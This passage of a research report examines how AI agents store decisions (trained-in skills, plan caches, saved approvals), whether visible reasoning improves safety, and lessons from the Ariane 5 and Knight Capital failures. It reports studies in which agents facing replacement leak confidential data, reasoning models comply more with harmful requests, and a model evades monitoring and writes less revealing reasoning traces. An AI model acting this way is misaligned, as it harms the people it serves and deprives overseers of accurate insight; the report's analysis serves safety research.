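Detecting the sentences that referred to the skill and excluding them from what the model learned to produce worked better. This cut references in test runs by 72.5 to 94.6% without a detectable loss of task success. For one shopping agent, references fell from 46.0% to 3.4%, while excluding randomly chosen sentences had no such effect. Further reinforcement learning on task success alone left 69 to 86% of the references, because the reward didn't depend on whether a cited source existed.

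False references make an agent harder to check. If the shop's agent writes "according to the refund policy", a manager who reads its log may assume it has opened the current policy. Removing the references makes the log more accurate, but the procedure stays in the weights, so a log without them doesn't show that the agent has stopped following it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three versions of an agent all looked for a lamp on a desk or side table. One cited the missing skill, and the other two gave ordinary reasons for the same choice.

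### Skills that disappear and come back

A trained-in skill can also stop working when the model learns another one. Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, divided 100 skills into five families and trained a model on one family after another. In tests, the model received only the user's request and had to produce the exact sequence of tool calls. The table shows the model's success on the second family before and during training on the third.

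| Training method | Before the next family | Training steps until success reached zero | At that point, with the skill's name supplied | With the name, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 77.45% | 8 | 76.96% | 58.82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.31% | 6 | 84.07% | 57.60% |
| SKILL0 | 84.07% | 10 | 77.70% | 0% |

Within ten steps of training on the new family of requests, the model failed every request from the earlier family. Adding the exact name of the required skill to the request restored most of its success, so the model had kept most of what it had learned. The name identified the skill but not the details to fill in. When given the name, a model without the earlier training chose the right skill for 92.65% of requests but never completed the whole task correctly, so the name alone can't explain the recovery. With further training on the new family,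 adding the name became less effective.

Both stages are a problem for safety. An agent that has learned to check refund claims for fraud might stop doing so after its developer trains it to handle exchanges. A developer who trains an agent on a new refund procedure might no longer see the old one in ordinary tests, but a customer could bring it back by mentioning it by name. Qiu and colleagues tested neither case, but their results are a reason to use several wordings, including some that name the old procedure, when checking that it has gone.

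Their remedy is to keep the main model fixed and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each skill family. The system freezes each adapter when its training ends, and a separate classifier learns which one to use for each request. The success rate averaged 65.95% across the five families, 14.3 percentage points above the best comparable method that stored no old examples. This design could also make it easier to withdraw a learned procedure, because a developer could remove one adapter without retraining the others. But each adapter contained between 9 and 40 skills, so removing the refund rule this way could also remove many useful skills.

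### How can a developer tell what a model has internalized?

A natural way to test whether a model has learned a procedure is to compare its scores with and without the skill text. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, point out that the difference can be close to zero for two reasons. A two-point difference could come from a model that scores 90% with the text and 88% without it, which has probably learned the procedure, or from one that scores 10% with the text and 8% without it, which can't do the task either way.

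Both cases occur in practice. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of 49 public software engineering skills, 39 of which made no difference to the pass rate. For 24 of those, the model passed every task with or without the skill. For the other 15, it failed some tasks, and its pass rate was the same with or without the skill. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the difference in pass rate would still be zero.

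Wang and colleagues instead score the model without the skill. They count a high score only if the skill helps some other model on the same task, because otherwise the task may just be easy. Nearly half of the high scores in their main collection failed this check. They also tested rules for removing skills on separate tasks. A published rule based on the difference between scores with and without the skill removed 45% of the skills that the model could not carry out even with the text, compared with 14% for a rule based on the score without the skill.

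Even the better rule was only moderately consistent. Its agreement between two tasks for the same skill was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule based on the difference scored 0.23. Results also differed between models, so anyone who changes models would have to test again.

A high score shows that a model can do the task, but not how it has stored the procedure. A refund model might have learned a fixed limit of $50, or it might have learned to apply whatever limit its prompt contains. Either way, it would pass every test in which the limit is $50. To find out which it learned, the shop would have to put other limits in the prompt and see whether the approvals change.

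### Correcting a procedure that has no file

A manager can edit a skill file in a minute, but a trained-in rule requires either more training or an instruction that overrides it.

Retraining a small model can be quick. Liu and colleagues took about 1.25 hours to train a skill into a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with about 19 hours for SKILL0's method. But the developer also needs examples of the new procedure and has to check that other skills still work. To simply reverse the earlier training, the developer needs a copy of the model saved before it, and restoring that copy also loses everything the model has learned since.

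Changing a file may also have less effect on a model that has learned to work without files. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 228 tasks that still required a skill, for example because they depended on private information. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model called a skill on 50.0% of these tasks. After training only on transcripts with the skill text removed, it called one on 13.2%. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 65.4% to 7.0%.

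When the training data included one transcript in which the agent loaded a skill for every four in which it didn't, the rates stayed at 52.6% and 65.8%. This mix also reduced the benefit on tasks without skill text. For the smaller model, a judge's quality scores rose by 42.8% instead of 54.4%. Developers who want to be able to correct an agent through its files may therefore have to accept a smaller improvement.

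#### Do instructions override what training put in?

Writing the new limit into the prompt is the quickest correction, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt contained a short false statement that contradicted what a model had learned. In all three model families, the versions trained to follow instructions rejected the false statement more often than the versions without that training, and relied more on their stored knowledge. Users would often want a model to reject a false statement, but a model that has learned the old refund limit could also reject the new, correct one. These tests used facts rather than procedures, so they are only indirect evidence.

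Other findings suggest that familiar patterns can be hard to correct. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite two studies. Jang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models override explicit instructions in favor of familiar patterns, and Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models keep acting on familiar rules after a puzzle game changes them. Liu and colleagues warn that a model that recalls rules missing from its prompt may keep following them when they conflict with its visible instructions. They cite a 2026 report by Schaeffer and Räuker that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled and enforced hidden test rules.

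*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a contrary result. Tülu 3, an openly available model, sometimes rejected true statements as though they were false. Adding earlier exchanges to the prompt reduced this habit, even when those exchanges showed the bad behavior, though examples of the right behavior worked best. This is probably because the model learned the habit from short prompts, and the longer prompts no longer resembled them. A shop's agent might not benefit in the same way if it learned its refund rule from prompts like the ones it receives at work.

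The shop can test an override before relying on it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of whether models can set aside trained conventions, includes two suitable test designs. In one, the prompt contradicts established facts, and the model must answer only from the text provided. In the other, later instructions in the prompt cancel earlier ones. For refunds, the shop could put a $20 limit in the prompt and send requests for $15, $35 and $60. Only the $35 request shows whether the override works, because the trained limit and the new one give the same answer for the other two. The shop should also run the test on a copy of the model without the refund training, since that copy might misread the instruction too.

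## Experiments comparing models with and without visible reasoning

Reusing a stored decision removes a safeguard only if reasoning makes the agent safer. It may not, because a model that writes out its reasoning might reach the answer it would have given anyway, or reason its way into doing something it would otherwise have refused.

This is fairly easy to test with some models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can either write out their reasoning before they answer or answer immediately, depending on a short tag in the prompt. The weights are the same in both modes, so researchers can send one model the same harmful requests with reasoning on and off. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would be less informative because their training also differs.

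Switching reasoning off doesn't remove it completely, though. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that the direct-answer mode of models with this switch behaves like a softened form of thinking. Comparing the two modes may therefore understate what a model would lose if it stopped reasoning altogether.

### Does reasoning make a model safer?

In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of reasoning on safety depends on the model's size. Their benchmark has 1,128 harmful requests, spread evenly over six subjects and three levels of risk. With reasoning on, mid-sized Qwen3 models refused more often, and the answers they did give were less dangerous and harder to act on. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) became riskier. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to an excessive tendency to help, since it often treated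 a malicious aim as a reasonable premise.

Two other teams found that reasoning also made mid-sized models less safe. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, sent 2,000 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B. The model gave harmful answers to 30.9% of them with reasoning off and 41.5% with it on, a difference too large to be chance. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, tested four Qwen3 models on harmful requests and math problems.

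| Model | Harmful responses, reasoning off | Harmful responses, reasoning on | Math accuracy, off | Math accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% | 22.94% | 8.33% | 35.09% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% | 15.72% | 15.00% | 43.14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% | 23.12% | 11.67% | 42.86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% | 41.67% | 42.11% |

Reasoning made three of the four models much better at math and all four more willing to help with harmful requests. The fourth model did almost as well at math with reasoning off, perhaps because it still worked through the problems in its answers. *Beyond SFT* (2025), which used a different set of requests, also reports that Qwen3-8B was less safe with reasoning on.

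The teams used different requests, judges and measures. Gao and colleagues rated how dangerous and practical each answer was, while the other two teams counted answers that a judge classed as harmful. A model that gave harmful answers more often, but milder ones, could look safer on the first measure and less safe on the second. But that can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Gao and colleagues' mid-sized models also refused more often. The cause remains unclear, so nobody can assume that switching reasoning on will make a model safer.

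The kind of reasoning also affects how often models respond harmfully. Yan and colleagues inserted a sentence at the start of the reasoning that committed the model to a shortcut, such as looking for easy confirmation of its first idea. Across eight models, this raised the rate of harmful responses by about 10% on average, compared with telling the models to avoid such shortcuts.

When reasoning is off, Qwen3's answer follows an empty reasoning block. Some components of Qwen3-4B draw heavily on that block when the model refuses, and disabling them reduced refusals more than disabling random components did. The empty block may therefore act as a cue to refuse. An agent that skips reasoning because it has found a stored plan wouldn't necessarily get that cue.

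### Is the decision made before the reasoning?

Reasoning can't protect a model much if the model has already settled on its answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) looked for signs of this in four openly available models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests and included 2,885 harmless ones because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. Four classifier models labeled each final answer as a refusal or not.

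Ri and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model would eventually refuse a request, using the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than guessing, so the information was in the internal state and not in the text.

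They then cut each reasoning trace after its first fifth and had the model produce eight final answers from that point. If $q$ is the share of the eight that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is:

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 for every model. One differing answer out of eight gives $4 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \approx 0.44$, so all eight must have agreed in more than half of cases. The remaining four-fifths of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

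Ri and colleagues also ran each request 32 times with reasoning on and 32 times with it off. The majority outcome was the same for between 70% and 97% of requests. Reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made three of the models more compliant in general and GPT-OSS-20B more inclined to refuse.

The traces can still look like deliberation. In 15 to 34% of them, the text swung at least once between favoring refusal and favoring compliance. To test whether these swings affected the final answer, Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from the text just before each swing and 100 from the text just after it. Between 71 and 92% of the swings had no detectable effect, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The swings that had an effect nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the text,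 so the traces do sometimes show real deliberation, but rarely.

Reasoning can be useful even when its outcome is predictable. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are so plainly harmful that any sensible process would reject them. The first fifth of a trace could also contain some deliberation. Ri and colleagues tested only moderately sized models, so larger ones may behave differently.

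If the finding holds, though, it changes how to interpret comparisons of models with reasoning on and off. Developers train models at length to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal can be a decision stored in the model's weights. A model that has decided whether to refuse before it starts writing is acting on that stored decision, however thoughtful the text looks, so switching its reasoning off would remove little deliberation.

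### Training a model to reason about its rules

The case for deliberation looks better when a model has learned what to deliberate about. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a model the text of written safety rules and training it to reason about them before it answers. It works like this:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
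2. It puts the relevant safety rules in the model's prompt and collects reasoning and answers that refer to them. It then removes the rules from the prompts.
3. It trains the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason from them without seeing them.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can read the rules scores the answers.

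The o1 model was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But o1 differed from those models in many ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The second step resembles the methods that train a skill into a model by removing the skill's text, but here the model stores the rules and still works out how they apply to each case. That should help with unfamiliar cases but not with changed rules, because the model could reason correctly from the old version of a policy after it changes.

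*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this method on agents. The agent manages a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The training examples were simple conversations, so the experiment tests whether what the model learned carries over to a very different situation. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

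| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning about the rules | 48% | 14% |
| Documents discussing the rules, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Training on reasoning helped both models, and with many more examples it brought Qwen3-32B close to zero. This training used only the imitation stage of deliberative alignment, not the reinforcement learning. The documents made the training much more effective for a given number of examples. Models trained on the documents and then on examples without written reasoning did better than models trained only on examples with reasoning. Training can apparently store some of the benefit of deliberation, provided the model also learns the point of its rules.

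Documents that explained the purpose of each rule, instead of only stating it, also made some models less likely to reinterpret their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. The rate fell from 20% to 2% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 6% to 0% for Qwen3-32B. The shop's refund rule, which records "approve under $50" without a reason, would be open to the same kind of misuse.

Results from OpenAI's newer models also suggest that reasoning improves safety, though less directly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says reasoning helps the company's models follow safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them. GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones, and it was better at avoiding harmful actions in agent tasks. None of Ri and colleagues' models improved on both harmful and harmless requests when reasoning was switched on.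 But OpenAI also changed its training data and grading, so Astra's improvement can't be credited to reasoning alone.

Deliberative alignment can also leave old behavior in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones, then drew eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests that had first led to an unsafe response got a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe responses were closer to what the model would have written before training. Choosing the response that least resembled the original model's output reduced attack success by 28 to 35% on three benchmarks.

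This result can be reconciled with Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is fixed early, because they continued the same piece of reasoning several times, while Pathmanathan and Huang started again from the request. A model could often reach a different decision on a fresh attempt and still rarely change its decision partway through one. Several separate attempts may therefore be more useful than one long one when an agent faces a high-stakes decision.

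### The value of a trace that people can read

Even when reasoning doesn't improve a decision, it leaves text that a person or another model can inspect. If the shop's agent writes "the limit is $50, so this $35 refund needs no approval", a manager who knows the new limit can see the mistake. An agent that runs a stored rule may leave only a record of the payment, which looks like the correct payments from before the change.

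A model that makes better decisions doesn't always produce a more readable reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers told it to. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the reasoning, a less revealing trace could account for some of the drop.

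A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its decision. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can fail to do so, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. Testers can add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.
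- The model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the words don't describe what it is computing. Testers can alter the trace and see whether the answer changes as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Testers can reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops.

Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of these tests. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its evaluations, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations, but OpenAI found no sign of information hidden in the wording. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than its past models' reasoning, but still legible and informative. The developers ran most of these evaluations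 themselves and used different methods, so the results can't show whose reasoning traces are most reliable.

Most of the swings that Ri and colleagues reported appeared in the text after the model had in effect decided, which is evidence of the first kind of failure. A manager who read such a trace might believe that the agent had weighed a risk when the choice was already settled.

Even a faithful trace may not help a monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness and monitorability as separate links in a chain that, for an agent, continues from reasoning to action. The shop's agent could truthfully report that it is following a $50 limit, and a monitor would see nothing wrong unless it knew that the current limit is $20.

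To measure how much a reasoning trace helps a monitor, Davies and Bearman recommend comparing a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that sees only the actions. The shop could use this comparison to estimate how much oversight it loses when its agent stops reasoning through refunds. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 unauthorized refunds with the reasoning and 30 without it, the shop misses 50 more when the agent skips the reasoning, even if the agent's decisions are no worse.

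### What chat tests leave open

Most of these experiments test whether a model accepts or refuses a single request that itself contains the evidence of harm. A request for a $35 refund on a cracked lamp is harmless in itself; the problem is a new refund limit in a policy document that the agent hasn't opened. Reasoning can prevent the mistake only if it leads the agent to check the document, which a chat test gives the model no opportunity to do.

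Switching reasoning off also differs from reusing a plan. A model with its reasoning off still responds to each request afresh, whereas an agent with a plan cache starts from a procedure that seems to have worked before, and a smaller model may carry it out. The stored procedure could make the agent safer than a quick fresh answer would, because careful reasoning went into it. It could also make the agent less safe, because the agent may treat the question as already settled.

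An experiment could vary the stored rule and visible reasoning separately. In the test suggested earlier, agents with and without the stored $50 rule decide whether to open a file containing the new $20 limit. The shop could run this test with reasoning switched on for half of each group, and record how often agents opened the file before paying $35 and how often they needlessly sent a $15 request to staff. If agents with the stored rule opened the file no more often with reasoning on, reasoning would have given the shop a longer record of the mistake without preventing it.

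## Deployed systems and accident reports

Outside experiments, people already store decisions for agents on a large scale, mostly as skills. *Repo2Skill-Evo* notes that PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, comes with skills for jobs such as debugging. *Beyond Gain* reports that the largest public skill hubs hold up to about 100,000 entries. Li and colleagues' count of just over two million may be so much higher because it can include duplicates. Hub operators can't easily tell which entries to withdraw, because entries usually arrive without a task to test them on and each one serves several models whose abilities change with every release.

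Agents seem to load skills less often than these numbers suggest. For *SkillCore*, Liu and colleagues collected 3,352,057 records of real agent work. In 108,514 of them (3.2%), the agent successfully loaded a skill and then took at least one further action. The researchers say the figure is low because most users don't ask for skills. The figure comes from a single collection and counts only explicit calls to a skill-loading tool. It leaves out plan caches, retrieved notes and anything trained into a model's weights, so the share of work that relies on some stored decision may be much higher.

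Some popular tools for building agents don't reuse plans unless a developer adds that feature. In *Do your tool-using agents re-plan the same task every single time?*, a thread siddhu1716 started on LangChain's forum, one practitioner explains that LangChain's standard agent ignores earlier runs and plans afresh each time. The same practitioner warns developers who build their own plan store against loose matching. "Export active users" and "export users active in the last 30 days" sound nearly the same but need different plans, and the wrong plan would produce a plausible file with no error. A homemade store also has no way to withdraw a plan when a tool the plan uses changes. This is one practitioner's opinion, though it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that loose matching made their plan cache less accurate.

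### What happens to a skill after somebody copies it

Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, studied how people maintain skills. They took 18,463 skills from the public registry skills.sh and 23,199 from 5,876 software projects on GitHub, then matched copies to their sources by name and wording. Among the skills for software engineering, they found 2,462 copies. Three-quarters of these were nearly identical in wording to the source when the project adopted them.

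Over half of the copies, 1,295, had no changes after adoption, and the sources of 40.2% of those changed later. In another 689 cases both the copy and the source changed, and 429 of these copies were changed independently instead of taking in the source's first update. In total, about 1,210 copies had a source that changed, and about 950 of them (79%) didn't follow it.

The 950 may not all be stale skills, because Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the updates corrected a mistake. They also counted a copy as diverging if its text matched the updated source by less than 99%, so the 429 could include copies that took in a correction but kept some local edits. Their data come from public projects, and a company with a private skill library may maintain it better. Still, if the shop in the refund example had copied its refund skill from a hub, and the skill's author later added the missing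 rule about gift cards, the shop would probably not have received the new rule.

When people do maintain skills, they mostly add to them. In a sample of 256 skills with no known source in the registry, additions outnumbered removals by about six to one. An outdated instruction is therefore likely to stay in the file next to newer ones. The only content people often deleted was licences and authorship claims in copied skills, which makes the source harder to find.

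People changed the instructions on how an agent should deal with its user, such as when to ask for confirmation, in fewer than 2% of the skills in each sample. An instruction to act without asking is therefore likely to stay in a skill. People changed strict rules more often, in 27.8% of the 256 skills, mostly by adding prohibitions.

An author could put an expiry date in the skill format's optional metadata field, which can hold anything. The field appears in 13.1% of the registry's skills and 10.4% of those in projects. Slightly more skills, 15.0% in the registry and 12.5% in projects, list tools that the agent may use without asking for approval.

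### Approvals that outlast the task

Users also store their own decisions when they give an agent standing approval. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command that could change something. The user can approve the command once, refuse it, or approve it and choose not to be asked again. A user who picks the last option for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, saves a rule that covers any command beginning with those words.

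According to Claude Code's documentation, this kind of rule is permanent and applies anywhere in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's files. Approvals to fetch pages from a specific website are also permanent, but approvals to edit files end with the session. Users can list and remove their saved rules. They can also write rules that forbid an action. Anthropic says these override any approval and apply even in the mode that skips all prompts.

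A saved rule covers the text of a command, not what the command does. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project currently defines. If someone later adds a step that wipes a database, the old approval covers that step too. In partial evaluation terms, the user approved the command for one particular script, but the rule records only the command's name.

Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show the user everything the rule would allow. This avoids one problem in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where agents wrote notes that recorded broader permission than the user had given. But the rule has no place for the user's reason or the date, so a colleague who reads it a year later can't tell whether the reason still applies.

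Suppose the shop ran its support agent on Claude Code and connected the payment system as an external tool. A saved approval names the tool but can't specify an amount, so it would allow refunds of any size. To enforce a limit, the shop would need a hook that looks up the current limit before each refund. The hook would keep working after the limit drops, and it can block a refund that a saved rule allows.

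An approval can also be broader than the user realizes. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation included `git * main` in a sample list of commands to allow. Git is a program that tracks changes to files. The star stands for any text, including an option that makes git run any other program named in the command, so the rule allows more than the routine work on a project's main version that it seems to describe. Claude Code now warns about such rules when it starts, which helps users who copied the sample long ago. The warning works only because the fault is visible in the rule's text, so it couldn't detect that the project's test script had changed.

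Narrow approvals can be tiresome. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes how its author wrote more than 80 of them for Claude Code and spent a week adjusting their wording. When the prompts kept coming, the author replaced the whole list with one broad approval. One person's account can't establish how common this is, but it shows why a user might carelessly grant broad permission after trying to set careful limits.

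### Why an incident report might miss the cause

The figures above count skills, edits and approvals, so they don't show how often a stored decision has led a deployed agent to do damage. Incident reports are the obvious place to look for such cases, but they could easily miss that a stored decision was the cause.

Suppose somebody investigates the shop's unauthorized $35 refunds. The log contains a valid request, a matching rule and a successful payment, with no errors. To find the cause, the investigator needs the exact text the agent loaded that day, the date somebody wrote it, and the policy at that time. If a manager has since corrected the rule and nobody kept the old version, the current file will look fine. If the rule is in the model's weights, there is no file to check. If a colleague gave a standing approval months earlier, the log may show only that the agent had permission.

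Finding a stale rule still doesn't prove that it caused the payment. As Cao's experiments showed, an agent can have an outdated procedure and make an unrelated mistake. The investigator would have to rerun the request many times, both with and without the rule. If the agent paid in nine out of ten runs with the rule and three out of ten without it, the rule made the payment more likely, but the agent might have paid that day anyway. An investigator who doesn't run this comparison will probably blame the incident on the model's poor judgment. A lack of incidents attributed to stored decisions would therefore be weak evidence that such harm is rare.

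Conventional software is easier to investigate because the code that ran is usually still available and can often be run again. Official investigators have traced two expensive accidents to decisions that engineers made years earlier and didn't re-examine.

### Ariane 5: a safety margin from an older rocket

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software ran in two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One unit was active and the other was in reserve.

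One calculation converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. A larger number would cause an error, and any error would shut the unit down. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of causing such an error, but they protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three low enough.

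The horizontal speed variable stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the variable passed the limit and the reserve unit shut down. The active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke apart.

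The calculation aligned the units before launch and had no use in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had kept it running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that launch crews could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the feature. The Board presumes that the engineers left it in because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

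Nobody tested the units on Ariane 5's own trajectory, because the project's partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. Simulations of the whole flight used software stand-ins for the units, partly because the engineers considered the real ones already qualified. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

Reviewers were also unlikely to spot the assumption, because the source code didn't include the reason for leaving the variable unprotected. The Board found that even the original engineers hadn't fully analyzed what values the variable could take after lift-off. Ariane 4's successful flights had therefore made the decision look better supported than it was. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and keep the written justifications consistent with the code.

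The reserve unit didn't help because it ran the same software. It would have protected the rocket from a random hardware fault, but not from a wrong decision that both units shared. Similarly, a shop that has two agents check each refund gains little if both load the same outdated skill.

### Knight Capital: an old instruction with a new meaning

Knight Capital was a large American broker that used an automated system to send its customers' stock orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out how that system failed in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013), and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The failure developed over nine years:

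- In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which sent out a large order as a series of smaller ones. It left the code on its servers.
- In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
- In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
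- On August 1, 2012, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending out orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it hadn't meant to trade.

The original decision to leave the unused code in place was safe as long as nothing switched it on, and if something had, the counter would have stopped it. Moving the counter removed the second protection, and reusing the flag removed the first. On the eighth server, the flag still matched the stored procedure, but its meaning had changed. A plan cache could fail the same way if a keyword such as "standard refund" took on a new meaning after the shop rewrote its policy.

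According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed the problem with the counter. Both checks would have required someone to look in the right place. Knight also lacked general checks that would have worked even if nobody remembered Power Peg. It didn't compare orders leaving the system with those that had entered it. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading.

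Knight did have a warning. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if everything that depends on it goes back as well. Similarly, a developer who restores last year's skill files in response to an agent's mistakes could bring back last year's refund limit.

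Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend drill after the market opened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC notes that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

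### What these accidents can't show about agents

Two accidents can't show how often stored decisions fail. They are well documented because they were so expensive, and nobody investigates reused software that works.

These cases may also overstate the danger of stale decisions for some agents. The Ariane software could not detect that it was on a different rocket, and Power Peg couldn't read the emails. A language model may notice that a stored rule conflicts with the rest of its prompt, though the *STALE* results suggest that it often won't when the change is only implied.

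In other ways, agents could be harder to control. Power Peg ran only when an order carried a particular flag, whereas an agent may apply a skill to any request that seems similar. Investigators reproduced the Ariane failure in simulation, but an agent's failure may be harder to reproduce because the agent may act differently each time it receives the same request.

The Ariane engineers could at least go through the code and list seven variables that might cause an error, but a developer can't make a similar list for a refund rule stored in a model's weights.

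## Detecting from outcomes that the world has changed

A developer who can't list the assumptions behind a stored decision can still track how often it works. If a plan that used to fail 5% of the time starts to fail 30% of the time, something has probably changed. It is hard to detect such a change quickly without raising a false alarm at every run of bad luck. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, at first to catch factory machines drifting out of adjustment. Few agents use their methods, and *SoK* describes active checks for this kind of change as largely absent from current skill systems.

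### Page's running score

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score $W$ for the stored decision and updates it after each use:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{P_1(x_n)}{P_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is the latest result, a success or a failure. $P_0$ is the probability of that result while the decision is still good, and $P_1$ is its probability after the change. The logarithm of $P_1/P_0$ is positive if the result is more likely after the change than before, and negative if it is less likely. When $W$ reaches a threshold $h$, the system raises an alarm.

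If the plan's failure rate rises from 5% to 30%, each failure adds $\ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79$ to the score and each success subtracts 0.31, because $\ln(0.70/0.95) = -0.31$. While the plan is sound, the score falls by 0.20 per use on average and keeps returning to zero. After the change, it rises by an average of 0.32 per use. With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes after about 15 uses on average, including four or five failures.

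*Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains that the reset at zero keeps old successes from delaying the alarm. Without the reset, 1,000 good uses would lower the score to about −200, and the score would need another 600 uses after the change to get back to zero.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. These are approximate averages for the same example:

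| Threshold | Uses between false alarms | Uses before the change is detected | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 15 | 4 or 5 |
| 7 | 10,000 | 21 | 6 |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and delays detection by about three more uses. This is a good tradeoff, and no method can do much better. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that any detector's delay has lower bounds, which CUSUM approaches as false alarms become rare.

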